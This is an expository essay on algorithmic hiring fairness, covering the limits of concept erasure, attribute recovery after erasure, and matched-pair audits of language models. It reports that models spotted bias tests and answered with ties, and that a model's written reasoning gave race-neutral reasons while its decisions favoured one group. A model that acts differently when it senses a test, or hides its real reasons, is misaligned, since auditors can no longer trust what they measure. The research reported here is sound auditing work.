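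### Equal averages and unequal rates

*LEACE* uses the term "statistical parity" for its guarantee that every linear predictor has the same average output in each group. This guarantee covers average scores before the cut-off, not the share of each group above it. A developer could easily mistake it for a guarantee of equal selection rates, because "statistical parity" is also a name for demographic parity.

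Suppose that the scores after erasure follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 in both groups, but that the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The selection rates then depend on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.51 |
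| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.14 |

Group B has more people at both extremes, so a selective employer accepts a larger share of group B and a lenient one accepts a larger share of group A. The rates are equal only when the cut-off is at the shared average. An employer with few places to fill will set its cut-off far above that average, and the ratio between the groups' selection rates moves further from 1 as the cut-off rises.

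Equal average scores guarantee equal selection rates if the score distributions also have the same shape and spread in each group. For example, if the original representation is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix in both groups, LEACE makes the two distributions identical. Without such an assumption, the selection rates can differ by almost any amount. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0, while 99% of group B score 1 and 1% score −99. Both averages are 0, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects 99% of group B and nobody from group A.

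Matching the spread as well would rule out that case, but selection rates could still differ in others. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) note in *KINDER* that a method called QLEACE guards against quadratic predictors. Doing so requires the groups to have equal variances and covariances as well as equal averages. Suppose that group A's scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that half of group B score 1 and the other half −1. The averages and standard deviations match, but a cut-off of 0.9 selects 18% of group A and 50% of group B.

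### A bound for yes-or-no decisions

A different measure of guardedness does limit the gap. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked how much a linear classifier's predictions can reveal about an attribute that a linear eraser has removed. The data processing inequality doesn't answer this because it covers all the information in a representation. A linear eraser removes only the information that linear predictors can use, and later processing can make some of the rest usable to them.

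One of their results measures guardedness by accuracy. Let ε be the margin by which the best linear classifier beats a constant guess of the group, and let s_A and s_B be the selection rates. If the groups are equally large, every linear yes-or-no classifier satisfies

|s_A − s_B| + |(1 − s_A) − (1 − s_B)| ≤ 4ε

The first term is the gap in selection rates and the second is the gap in rejection rates. The two gaps are always equal, so the gap in selection rates is at most 2ε. This holds whatever the base rates are.

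The proof uses the decision to guess each person's group, as Feldman and colleagues did for the disparate impact ratio. Suppose that group B has the higher selection rate, and guess that everyone selected belongs to B and everyone rejected to A. If the groups are equally large, the guess is right for a share (1 + s_B − s_A)/2 of people, which beats a coin toss by (s_B − s_A)/2. The decision rule is linear, so this guess is also a linear classifier and cannot beat a coin toss by more than ε. The gap in selection rates, s_B − s_A, is therefore at most 2ε.

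In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the best linear guess is that everyone above about 1.36 belongs to group B, which is right 58.1% of the time. That makes ε about 0.081 and the bound 0.32. At a cut-off of 1, the groups' selection rates differ by 0.15 and so do their rejection rates, for a total of 0.30, which is close to the bound.

Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss, such as log loss. The share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss, so when the group averages are equal, a linear classifier can still be right 58.1% of the time, or 99.5% of the time in the case where 99% of group B score 1. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a related mismatch, in which a classifier that always gives the correct group a probability barely above one half has almost the same log loss as a coin toss, yet its guesses are always right. A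 developer who wants to use the bound therefore has to measure accuracy directly.

The developer also has to weight the groups equally. Suppose that 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, with the same score distributions as before. Always guessing A is right 90% of the time, and the best linear classifier is right only 90.6% of the time, so ε is about 0.006. Ignoring the condition on group sizes would give a bound of 0.02, but the selection rates at a cut-off of 1 are still 15.9% and 30.9%, and the gap is still 0.30. When one group is small, a representation can look almost perfectly erased on a test of overall accuracy even though selection rates can still differ widely.

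### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Earlier researchers had assumed that linear erasure would also protect against linear classifiers that choose among several classes. Ravfogel and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the two groups occupy opposite quadrants of a plane.

Suppose that software assigns each applicant to one of four departments using a representation with two coordinates, x and y. Half of group A are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). Half of group B are at (−1, 1) and half at (1, −1). Both group averages are (0, 0), so the representation is linearly guarded. The software calculates a linear score for each department and picks the highest:

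| Applicant | Engineering: x + y | Sales: −x + y | Finance: −x − y | Support: x − y | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, at (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Engineering |
| Group A, at (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Finance |
| Group B, at (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Sales |
| Group B, at (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Support |

Each department's average score is 0 in both groups, as linear guardedness requires. But assigning each person to the department with the highest score is not a linear operation, and here it separates the groups completely. Engineering and finance receive only people from group A, and sales and support only people from group B. A yes-or-no classifier couldn't separate the groups completely, but it could still do great harm by selecting only the people at (1, 1) for interviews, who make up half of group A and none of group B.

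Ravfogel and colleagues proved more generally that whenever straight boundaries divide the representations into regions that each contain only one group, some multiclass linear classifier reveals nearly everything about group membership, even if the representation is linearly guarded.

They then tested how much this matters in practice, using BERT representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios. They removed gender with RLACE, after which linear classifiers could predict gender with accuracy no more than 2% above always guessing the majority. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the resulting vectors to tell professions apart, and adversarial classifiers to sort people into arbitrary classes that revealed as much as possible about gender.

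For binary classification, Ravfogel and colleagues used 15 random pairs of professions. The ordinary classifiers revealed little about gender. The adversarial ones revealed more, though less than the original representations. The adversarial classifiers revealed much more when there were more classes, and four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost completely. However, those classes were unrelated to professions, and the researchers caution that ordinary classifiers would not necessarily leak the same information. They measured information about gender rather than gaps in selection rates.

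These results are fairly reassuring for an employer who trains a yes-or-no classifier in good faith. They are much less reassuring for the arrangement Zemel and colleagues proposed, in which a regulator edits the data so that nobody has to trust the vendor, because a vendor who wanted to discriminate could build an adversarial classifier.

### Recovering an attribute after erasure

An adversarial classifier whose output feeds a second classifier is already a small neural network, and real systems often use much larger ones. A network can combine features in ways that no linear predictor can, so removing all the information about the protected attribute that linear predictors can use may still leave a lot that a network can use.

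The more accurately a classifier can recover the attribute from a representation, the larger the gap in selection rates can be. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and a classifier guesses people's group correctly with probability a. An employer who interviewed only the people the classifier assigned to group A would create a gap in selection rates of 2a − 1, which is 20 percentage points at 60% accuracy. A classifier trained for another purpose may produce a much smaller gap, but the representation doesn't prevent the larger one.

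Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a protected attribute can still be recoverable after one attempt to recover it fails. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the user's race from the network's representation. Each group contributed half of the tweets, and the race labels were estimated from users' locations and wording. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on a separate set of tweets not used in the adversarial training.

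By the formula above, an accuracy of 59.7% allows a gap of up to about 19 points. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, since the accuracy was 64.5% without it. But the encoder is trained only against the current version of the adversary, while a later attacker can train for any length of time on the finished encoder. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and several adversaries at once, which helped but did not remove race completely.

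In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found a similar problem in word embeddings. They studied the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and another that concentrates gender information in the last coordinate of each vector so that users can discard it. They set aside explicitly gendered words such as "mother" and selected the remaining words most strongly associated with men or women in the original embeddings.

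| Test of words' original gender association | Bolukbasi and colleagues' method: before | After | Last-coordinate method: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Nonlinear classifier, tested on 4,000 new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The clustering result is striking because the algorithm received no gender labels. Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could use such associations to favour men even if the résumés contained no explicitly gendered words. Their experiments were on words, so they don't show how often this happens to applicants.

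Researchers use trained classifiers both to find what to delete and to check the result. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that such a classifier gives weight to other features even in a setting designed to make it learn only the attribute, which weakens both uses. A method like INLP, which deletes whatever direction the classifier uses, can therefore delete useful information along with the attribute. The classifier's reliance on other features is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a network represents gender itself. It matters less for demographic parity, because a feature that merely correlates with gender can also produce unequal selection rates.

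### Information from other inputs

Even perfect erasure guarantees equal selection rates only when decisions depend on the erased representation alone. Combining the representation with a second input can reveal the attribute, sometimes more completely than the second input would by itself. For example, Feldman and colleagues' repair method can change both an 84 in group A and a 76 in group B to 80, so the repaired score doesn't reveal the group. The raw score is only weak evidence of the group, since some people in group B also score 84. But an employer who has both scores can tell that a person whose score fell from 84 to 80 belongs to group A.

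Information erased from one part of a language model can similarly return from another. The model keeps a separate vector for each piece of the text, and a mechanism called attention copies information between these vectors at every layer. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found that when they edited one vector at an early layer, attention to the unedited vectors in later layers partly undid the change. They therefore made their edits at the end, just before the model predicts the next word. A firm that sells résumé representations can likewise edit the final vector, but an employer who also gives its own model the résumé's text reintroduces the attribute.

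### Erasers that aim for full independence

Several recent methods try to remove everything that any classifier could use to predict the group. Many of them rely on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For a representation and a group label, HSIC is calculated from how similar the representations of each pair of people are and whether the two people belong to the same group. It is above zero if people's representations are more similar, on average, to those of their own group than to those of the other. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only when the representation and the group are independent.

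In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used HSIC in a method that repeats two steps. The first step trains an encoder so that its output depends less on the protected attribute but still depends on the original representation. The second rearranges that output to make useful information easier to preserve in the next round. A developer who knows the task can also supply its labels to help the encoder preserve the relevant information.

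Akbari and colleagues tested older erasure methods, including nonlinear ones, on biographies and tweets. With BERT's ordinary representations, even the most thorough method left gender or race predictable with accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points higher than always guessing the majority group. The margin was 12 to 14 points when they first fine-tuned BERT for the task. Obliviator brought accuracy close to that of the majority guess in every case.

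Erasure reduced accuracy more when the outcome was more closely tied to the group. In one test, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, and removing dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more than it did in less skewed samples. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence. If the skew is real, though, some of the loss is unavoidable. If half of all tweets are happy, for example, then 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy and 20% of the others are, so no classifier that labels equal shares of both groups as happy can be more than 70% accurate.

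To preserve information, Simai and colleagues instead train an encoder to compress the representation X into a code, and a decoder to try to reconstruct X from the code and the person's group label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and the group. If reconstruction were perfect and the code fully independent of the group, the code would hold as much information about X as any independent code can. This limit is H(X | Z), from *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

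This result assumes that X consists of the group and a remainder that is independent of the group. When base rates differ, part of what makes people qualified is statistically tied to their group, so the assumption fails. Simai and colleagues simulated such a case. As they strengthened the tie between one feature and the group, their method gradually lost that feature but kept the others, and the group stayed hidden. If the lost feature is a real qualification, an employer loses information it has good reason to want.

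They also measured demographic parity directly, using tweets in African-American or Standard American English that were labelled happy or sad. The table compares the accuracy of sentiment classifiers whose rates of predicting "happy" differed by about 3 percentage points between the dialects. All figures are approximate. A classifier that always guessed "happy" would be right 55% of the time.

| Eraser | Language model | Uses sentiment labels during erasure | Accuracy at a gap of about 3 points |
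|---|---|---|---|
| Simai and colleagues | BERT | No | 69% |
| Obliviator | BERT | Yes | 67% |
| Obliviator | BERT | No | 60% |
| Obliviator | DeepSeek | No | 61% |
| Obliviator | DeepSeek | Yes | Did not reach so small a gap |

This is the most direct evidence that erasure can bring selection rates close together while leaving a useful classifier. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off between accuracy and erasure, following the procedure used for Obliviator. A 3-point gap can also produce a low disparate impact ratio when an employer selects few people. For example, interview rates of 5% and 8% have a ratio of 0.63.

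Some information about dialect also remained. Simai and colleagues tested whether the representations were statistically independent of dialect after erasure, using 20 separate samples of held-out sentiment data. The test detected dependence in none of the samples when each contained 1,000 tweets, but in 4 with 2,000 tweets and in 10 with 5,000. The test should give a false alarm in about 1 sample in 20, so the results from the larger samples show that the dependence is real but weak. For BERT's original representations, the test detected dependence every time, even with 1,000 tweets. A large employer has many more than 5,000 applicants, enough for a classifier to learn a weak pattern if it helps to predict past decisions.

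How much of the attribute can be recovered also depends on the method used. In another task, the classifier had to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. A neural network recovered dialect from the erased code with 52.9% accuracy, but a much simpler method, which labels each tweet according to its nearest neighbours, reached 57.3%. Because the dialects were equally common in this dataset, 57.3% accuracy means that selection rates could still differ between them by about 15 percentage points.

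On the sentiment data, none of these additional attacks beat the majority guess by more than a percentage point. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because 63% of the tweets were in Standard American English. A rule that selected 30% of those tweets and 50% of the others would have a 20-point gap in selection rates, yet guessing the dialect from its selections would be slightly less accurate than always guessing Standard American English. The directly measured gap of 3 points is more informative, though it applies only to the classifiers that Simai and colleagues trained.

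Mogharabin and colleagues aim for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the choice of attacker. KINDER converts each representation into a long list of nonlinear features, calculates each group's average features, and deletes the directions in which the averages differ. LEACE does something similar with the original features, but equal averages over many nonlinear features are a much stronger condition. With rich enough features, this condition amounts to full independence.

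The simplest version of KINDER still has the weakness of methods that equalise only averages. Akbari and colleagues pointed out that older kernel methods, which also erase linearly in a space of nonlinear features, protect only against classifiers that are linear in that space. KINDER's more complex versions also compare variances and higher-order statistics. Mogharabin and colleagues acknowledge that the method equalises only the statistics the developer chooses and may leave other dependence on the protected attribute in place.

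Training on a finite sample may not achieve the full independence described in theorems. Simai and colleagues write that erasure can stop an attribute from influencing decisions but "is not a fairness guarantee", and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection. An employer that wants equal selection rates therefore still has to measure them with its own classifier and cut-off.

### Equal selection rates without erasure

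A system can also have equal selection rates when its representation clearly reveals the protected attribute. Group-specific thresholds equalise the rates without changing the representation. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that neural networks can learn to do something similar by themselves.

They trained neural networks on photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether a person was smiling. The training penalised differences between two groups' average scores, which pushed the networks towards demographic parity. For each of 72 pairs of predicted and protected attributes, they trained networks with 12 different penalty strengths. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recover the protected attribute from each network's last layer.

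As the penalty grew, the protected attribute tended to become easier to recover in 71 of the 72 combinations, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. Recovery should have become harder if parity worked by hiding the attribute. When the networks predicted whether a person was "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, recovery accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%.

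Lohaus and colleagues explain this with a network that has two outputs. One output, f(x), scores the person for the task, and the other, g(x), predicts the person's group as a number close to 0 or 1. The final score is

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

The number a₁ acts as a bonus or penalty for people who appear to belong to one group, and a₂ shifts everyone's score equally. A suitable a₁ makes the selection rates equal. This has nearly the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group, but the network predicts the group from the photograph, so nobody has to supply it. Both outputs are linear functions of the last layer, so a developer can merge them into one output, and the resulting network looks ordinary.

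On some tasks, the networks trained with the penalty made nearly the same decisions as this explicit construction. Lohaus and colleagues could identify people who would have received a favourable decision if their apparent sex or race had been different. They argue that this is disparate treatment, even though the networks never receive the protected attribute as an input after training. They don't expect the same behaviour from methods that remove the attribute from the final representation, but they leave open whether it occurs in earlier layers.

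Erasure can make this kind of correction impossible. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, an employer who knew each applicant's group could equalise the rates at 15.9% by using a cut-off of 1 for group A and 2 for group B, though group-specific cut-offs carry legal risk. An employer who receives only the erased scores can't tell which cut-off to apply to each applicant. The only shared cut-off that gives equal rates is 0, which would mean interviewing half of all applicants.

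## Why equal treatment of matched résumés does not give equal selection rates

Researchers who test language models for hiring bias rarely have a pool of real applicants whose race and gender they know, so they usually use a *matched-pair test*. They give the model two copies of one résumé that differ only in a signal of race or gender, such as the name, and check whether the decision changes. Editing a model's representations can greatly improve its results on this test. But a model that makes the same decision for both résumés in every pair can still select one group at a much lower rate than another, because real applicants from different groups don't submit otherwise identical résumés.

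### The matched-pair test

Economists developed the test to study human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in a later experiment, which sent more than 83,000 applications to large US companies.

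The test is easier to run on a language model, which doesn't retain the first résumé when it evaluates the second. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of matched résumés each and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in selection rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so those pairs don't affect the gap.

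The test uses a simple *counterfactual* definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same for an otherwise identical applicant from another group. Some developers also use this definition. Cohere writes in *Command A* (2025), a report on its language model, that a perfect model "would be invariant to the perturbation", where the perturbation is the change of demographic details.

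### Biases that appear with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether models that pass this test in a simple setting also pass it in a more realistic one. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open models whose internal activations they could edit. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less, averaged over the four instructions.

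Karvonen and Marks then added a description of the employer, taken from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to nearly 12, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in the three commercial models. Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted in the commercial models after the researchers deleted the diversity statements from the description, which had been an obvious possible cause. It also appeared when the description was of Palantir and the job was in Texas.

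Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her military IT skills were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. An employer who read only these explanations would not have discovered the bias.

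### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing. They estimated one direction for race and one for gender from a simple synthetic dataset in which names signalled the group. For an activation vector v, a direction u of length 1 and a neutral value b, the edit is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the coordinate of v along u, and the edit replaces it with b, as the earlier LEACE example replaced every first coordinate with 1. The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer of the model and to every piece of the text.

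The table shows the interview rates for white and Black candidates in the Meta setting, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

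The edit reduced every average gap in the table to less than 1 point, and average gaps stayed below 2.5 points in all the settings tested. It also worked when the résumés had no names and signalled race through affiliation with a historically Black college or a mostly white one, even though the race direction came from names. In that test, Mistral's average gap fell from 7.6 points to about 1.

Results for individual instructions were less consistent. With one instruction, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's gender gap from 3.6 to 5.4 points in favour of women. The published rates imply about 222 decisions for each gender, so 5.4 points is 12 decisions and could partly be chance. Still, an employer will probably use one instruction, and a small average gap across four doesn't guarantee a small gap for that one.

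The edit also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, whose rate for Black candidates fell to roughly the white rate, but not Gemma-3 12B, whose rates for both groups rose well above the higher of the two original rates. The edit apparently made Gemma-3 12B more lenient towards everybody. That model also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the others lost 1.1 points or less.

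Karvonen and Marks define bias only as the difference in interview rates between paired versions of the same résumés. They don't discuss demographic parity, equalized odds or the disparate impact ratio. They say their goal is to stop race and gender from influencing particular decisions, without necessarily removing every association with them from the model. They acknowledge that they studied only two races and two genders, and that their prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. Without such descriptions, tests provide little evidence of how a model would weigh the qualifications for a particular job.

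### Newer audits

In later studies, the size and direction of the bias depend on the model and the question. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of their 14 models to favour white names significantly. The models released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then brought it closer to zero, but they didn't test this explanation.

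Results conflict even for a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.92 points when it answered yes or no. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a study in which the model scored résumés out of 100. With a cut-off of 80, its biases raised Black women's chances of selection by 1.7 points and white women's by 1.4 points, and lowered Black men's by 1.4 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points.

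Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in a common form of the test. The models always declared a tie when asked to rank four copies of one file that differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A tie between obviously identical files therefore doesn't show how a model would treat ordinary applicants. To get a more informative ranking, the researchers mixed files of different quality and balanced them so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level.

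These reassuring results came from short prompts, mostly with the models' reasoning turned off. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts, and saw large gaps only when they added a company description. So the newer models may be fairer, but an employer using a long, detailed prompt can't assume they are. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise conclude that an audit certifies only the format and wording it tests.

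Bias can also appear in decisions other than who gets an interview. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. In every combination of model and recruiter role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this difference came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models in one recruiter role, but for only one of four in the other.

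Names are an imperfect signal as well. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that names can also suggest age, class and region. A gap between two sets of names may therefore partly reflect assumptions about class.

### Identical files and different applicants

Suppose an employer's model uses only the result of a job-related test, which 50% of group A and 30% of group B pass. It selects everyone who passes and nobody who fails. Changing the name on an application never changes the decision, so the matched-pair gap is zero. But the model selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.6.

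A little algebra shows what the matched-pair test leaves out. Let r be the content of a file apart from the name, and let f(r, z) be the chance of an interview for that content under a name that signals group z. If s_A and s_B are the selection rates, then

s_A − s_B = Σ P(r | A) × [f(r, A) − f(r, B)] + Σ [P(r | A) − P(r | B)] × f(r, B)

where each sum runs over all possible files. The expression before the plus sign is the *name effect*, the average change in group A's chances when its files carry A names instead of B names. A matched-pair test estimates it, provided that the test résumés resemble those of real applicants. The expression after the plus sign is the *file effect*, which comes from differences in what the two groups submit. A matched pair can't reveal it, because both copies have the same content. In the example, the name effect is zero and the file effect is 20 points.

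The two effects can also cancel out. Suppose the model favours group B by interviewing two-sevenths of the people with B names who fail the test. That adds 200 of the 700 who fail, so the model selects 500 people from each group and satisfies demographic parity. A matched-pair test on group A's files would show a gap of 14 points in favour of B names. If an edit removed this preference and changed nothing else, the model would pass the matched-pair test, but the disparate impact ratio would fall from 1 to 0.6.

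The biases that Karvonen and Marks removed consistently favored the same groups, so removing them could widen or narrow the gap in selection rates, depending on who applies. Their experiments can't show which, because every group had the same résumés. For the same reason, a matched-pair test that finds no difference can help an employer answer a claim of disparate treatment, but it doesn't rebut statistics about real applicants in a disparate impact case.

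*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a study by the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared selection rates for real applicants who had declared their race and gender, using about 10,000 pairings of candidates with jobs. The lowest ratio of selection rates for any racial group was at most 0.809 for the best general language models, and 0.957 for Eightfold's own product. Eightfold has an obvious interest in this result, and the ratios don't show whether the models responded to names, to other clues about race or to real differences in qualifications.

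### Three different aims

An employer who wants a fair model might have any of three aims:

- **Not using the attribute.** The decision stays the same if only the signal of race or gender changes.
- **Not using its proxies.** The decision also ignores features that reveal the group but have no bearing on the job, such as a postcode in many jobs.
- **Equalising outcomes.** The groups have equal selection rates, whatever their files contain.

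The model that reads only the test result achieves the first two but not the third. A model that ignored names but penalised applicants from certain postcodes would pass a test on matched résumés that differ only in name, yet it would still use a proxy for the protected attribute.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to measure these influences separately. They created 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics to relate education, experience, names and home states realistically to race and gender. They then split each protected attribute's effect on a model's scores into a part that runs through qualifications, a part that runs through names and addresses, and a remaining "direct" part.

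In 53 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, both qualifications and proxies had a significant effect. In 6, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have missed them. Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph, even though those résumés didn't state race or gender. They interpret this as the model inferring the attribute and using it. But a model can infer the attribute only from something in the résumé, so part of the "direct" effect may come from details of names or addresses that were lost when the analysis grouped them into broader categories.

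The line between a proxy and a qualification is also a matter of judgement. Yu and colleagues count education as a qualification and home state as a proxy. They say that other classifications are possible and that deciding which influences are fair is a normative question. Some features are both, such as fluency in Mandarin for a job that requires it.

If erasure is meant only to stop a model from using the attribute, unequal selection rates don't show that it failed. This is a good defence of Karvonen and Marks, who never promised equal rates, but a weaker one of the wider field, because Zemel and colleagues judged their representations by demographic parity from the start.

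Which aim an eraser serves also depends on the data used to fit it. In matched pairs, a test result has the same average in both groups, so an eraser such as LEACE does not remove it. In the employer's real pool, the averages are 0.5 and 0.3, so the result carries information about the group, which LEACE would remove. If the result were the only entry in the representation, LEACE would replace every pass and fail with the overall average of 0.4. The employer could then equalize selection rates only by interviewing everyone, interviewing nobody or drawing lots.

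Critics of the defence can answer that a job-related feature may itself reflect unequal opportunity. Perhaps fewer people in group B passed the test because their schools didn't teach the subject. A stricter definition, *counterfactual fairness*, accounts for this by requiring that the decision be the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group all along, with whatever schooling and work experience would have followed. If a rejected applicant from group B would have passed the test under those conditions, the decision was unfair by this definition, even though it satisfies every matched-pair test.

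This objection is strongest when the test underestimates what people in group B can do. If the test is accurate and the difference in skills is real, the injustice happened before anyone applied, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of it an employer should correct. Counterfactual fairness is also hard to apply because nobody can observe the life an applicant would have had in another group.

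### The data each aim requires

| Aim | What to compare | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the attribute | Decisions on the same file with different signals of the group | Typical résumés, the exact prompt in use, and names that people reliably associate with each group |
| Not using proxies | Decisions on files that differ in a suspected proxy but have the same qualifications | Applicants' groups, the contents of their files, and evidence about which features matter for the job |
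| Equalising outcomes | Selection rates among real applicants | Each applicant's group and the decision |

Testing whether a model uses the attribute is easiest, because the test requires neither applicants' real race or gender nor any record of job performance. But if 5.8% of pairs receive different decisions, as they did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an employer needs about 2,200 independent pairs to estimate the gap to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. The employer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

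Testing for proxies is harder. The employer needs to know applicants' groups to find out which features reveal them, and Yu and colleagues note that real résumé datasets usually omit this information for privacy reasons. The employer also needs evidence of what matters for the job. Past hiring decisions are poor evidence because they may unjustly favour some groups, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*.

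To find out whether the job-related test underestimates group B, the employer would need to know how well people from each group with the same score perform at work. It could hire a few randomly chosen applicants from each group who failed the test and compare their later performance, using a measure that doesn't depend on a biased manager.

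## What erasure does to equally qualified people when base rates differ

Suppose the job-related test is accurate, so 50% of group A and 30% of group B really are qualified. Suppose also that an eraser works as intended, so every linear score has the same average in both groups. If qualified people outscore unqualified people by the same average amount in both groups, group A's larger share of qualified people raises its average. The two averages can then match only if both qualified and unqualified people in group A score lower, on average, than their counterparts in group B.

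*Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives the size of this penalty. The paper is about privacy, specifically for hospitals that want to share image representations for one diagnosis without revealing other facts about their patients, but the same algebra applies to hiring.

### An offset of 0.2

Let m be the average score of a group's unqualified members, d the amount by which its qualified members outscore them on average, and p its base rate. The group's overall average is then

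(1 − p) × m + p × (m + d) = m + p × d

Linear guardedness makes this average equal in the two groups, so

m_A − m_B = p_B × d_B − p_A × d_A

If qualified people outscore unqualified people by d = 1 in both groups, the right-hand side is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so unqualified people in group A score 0.2 below unqualified people in group B. Since d is the same in both groups, qualified people in group A also score 0.2 below qualified people in group B.

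Suppose an employer scores applicants from two equally large groups, A and B, and interviews everyone who scores above 0.5. Before erasure, qualified applicants average 1 and unqualified applicants average 0 in both groups, and scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the simplest case, erasure lowers every score in group A by 0.1 and raises every score in group B by 0.1.

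| | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, everyone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average score, qualified | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Average score, unqualified | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 36% | 45% | 41% |
| True-positive rate | 84% | 84% | 79% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 16% | 12% | 21% |

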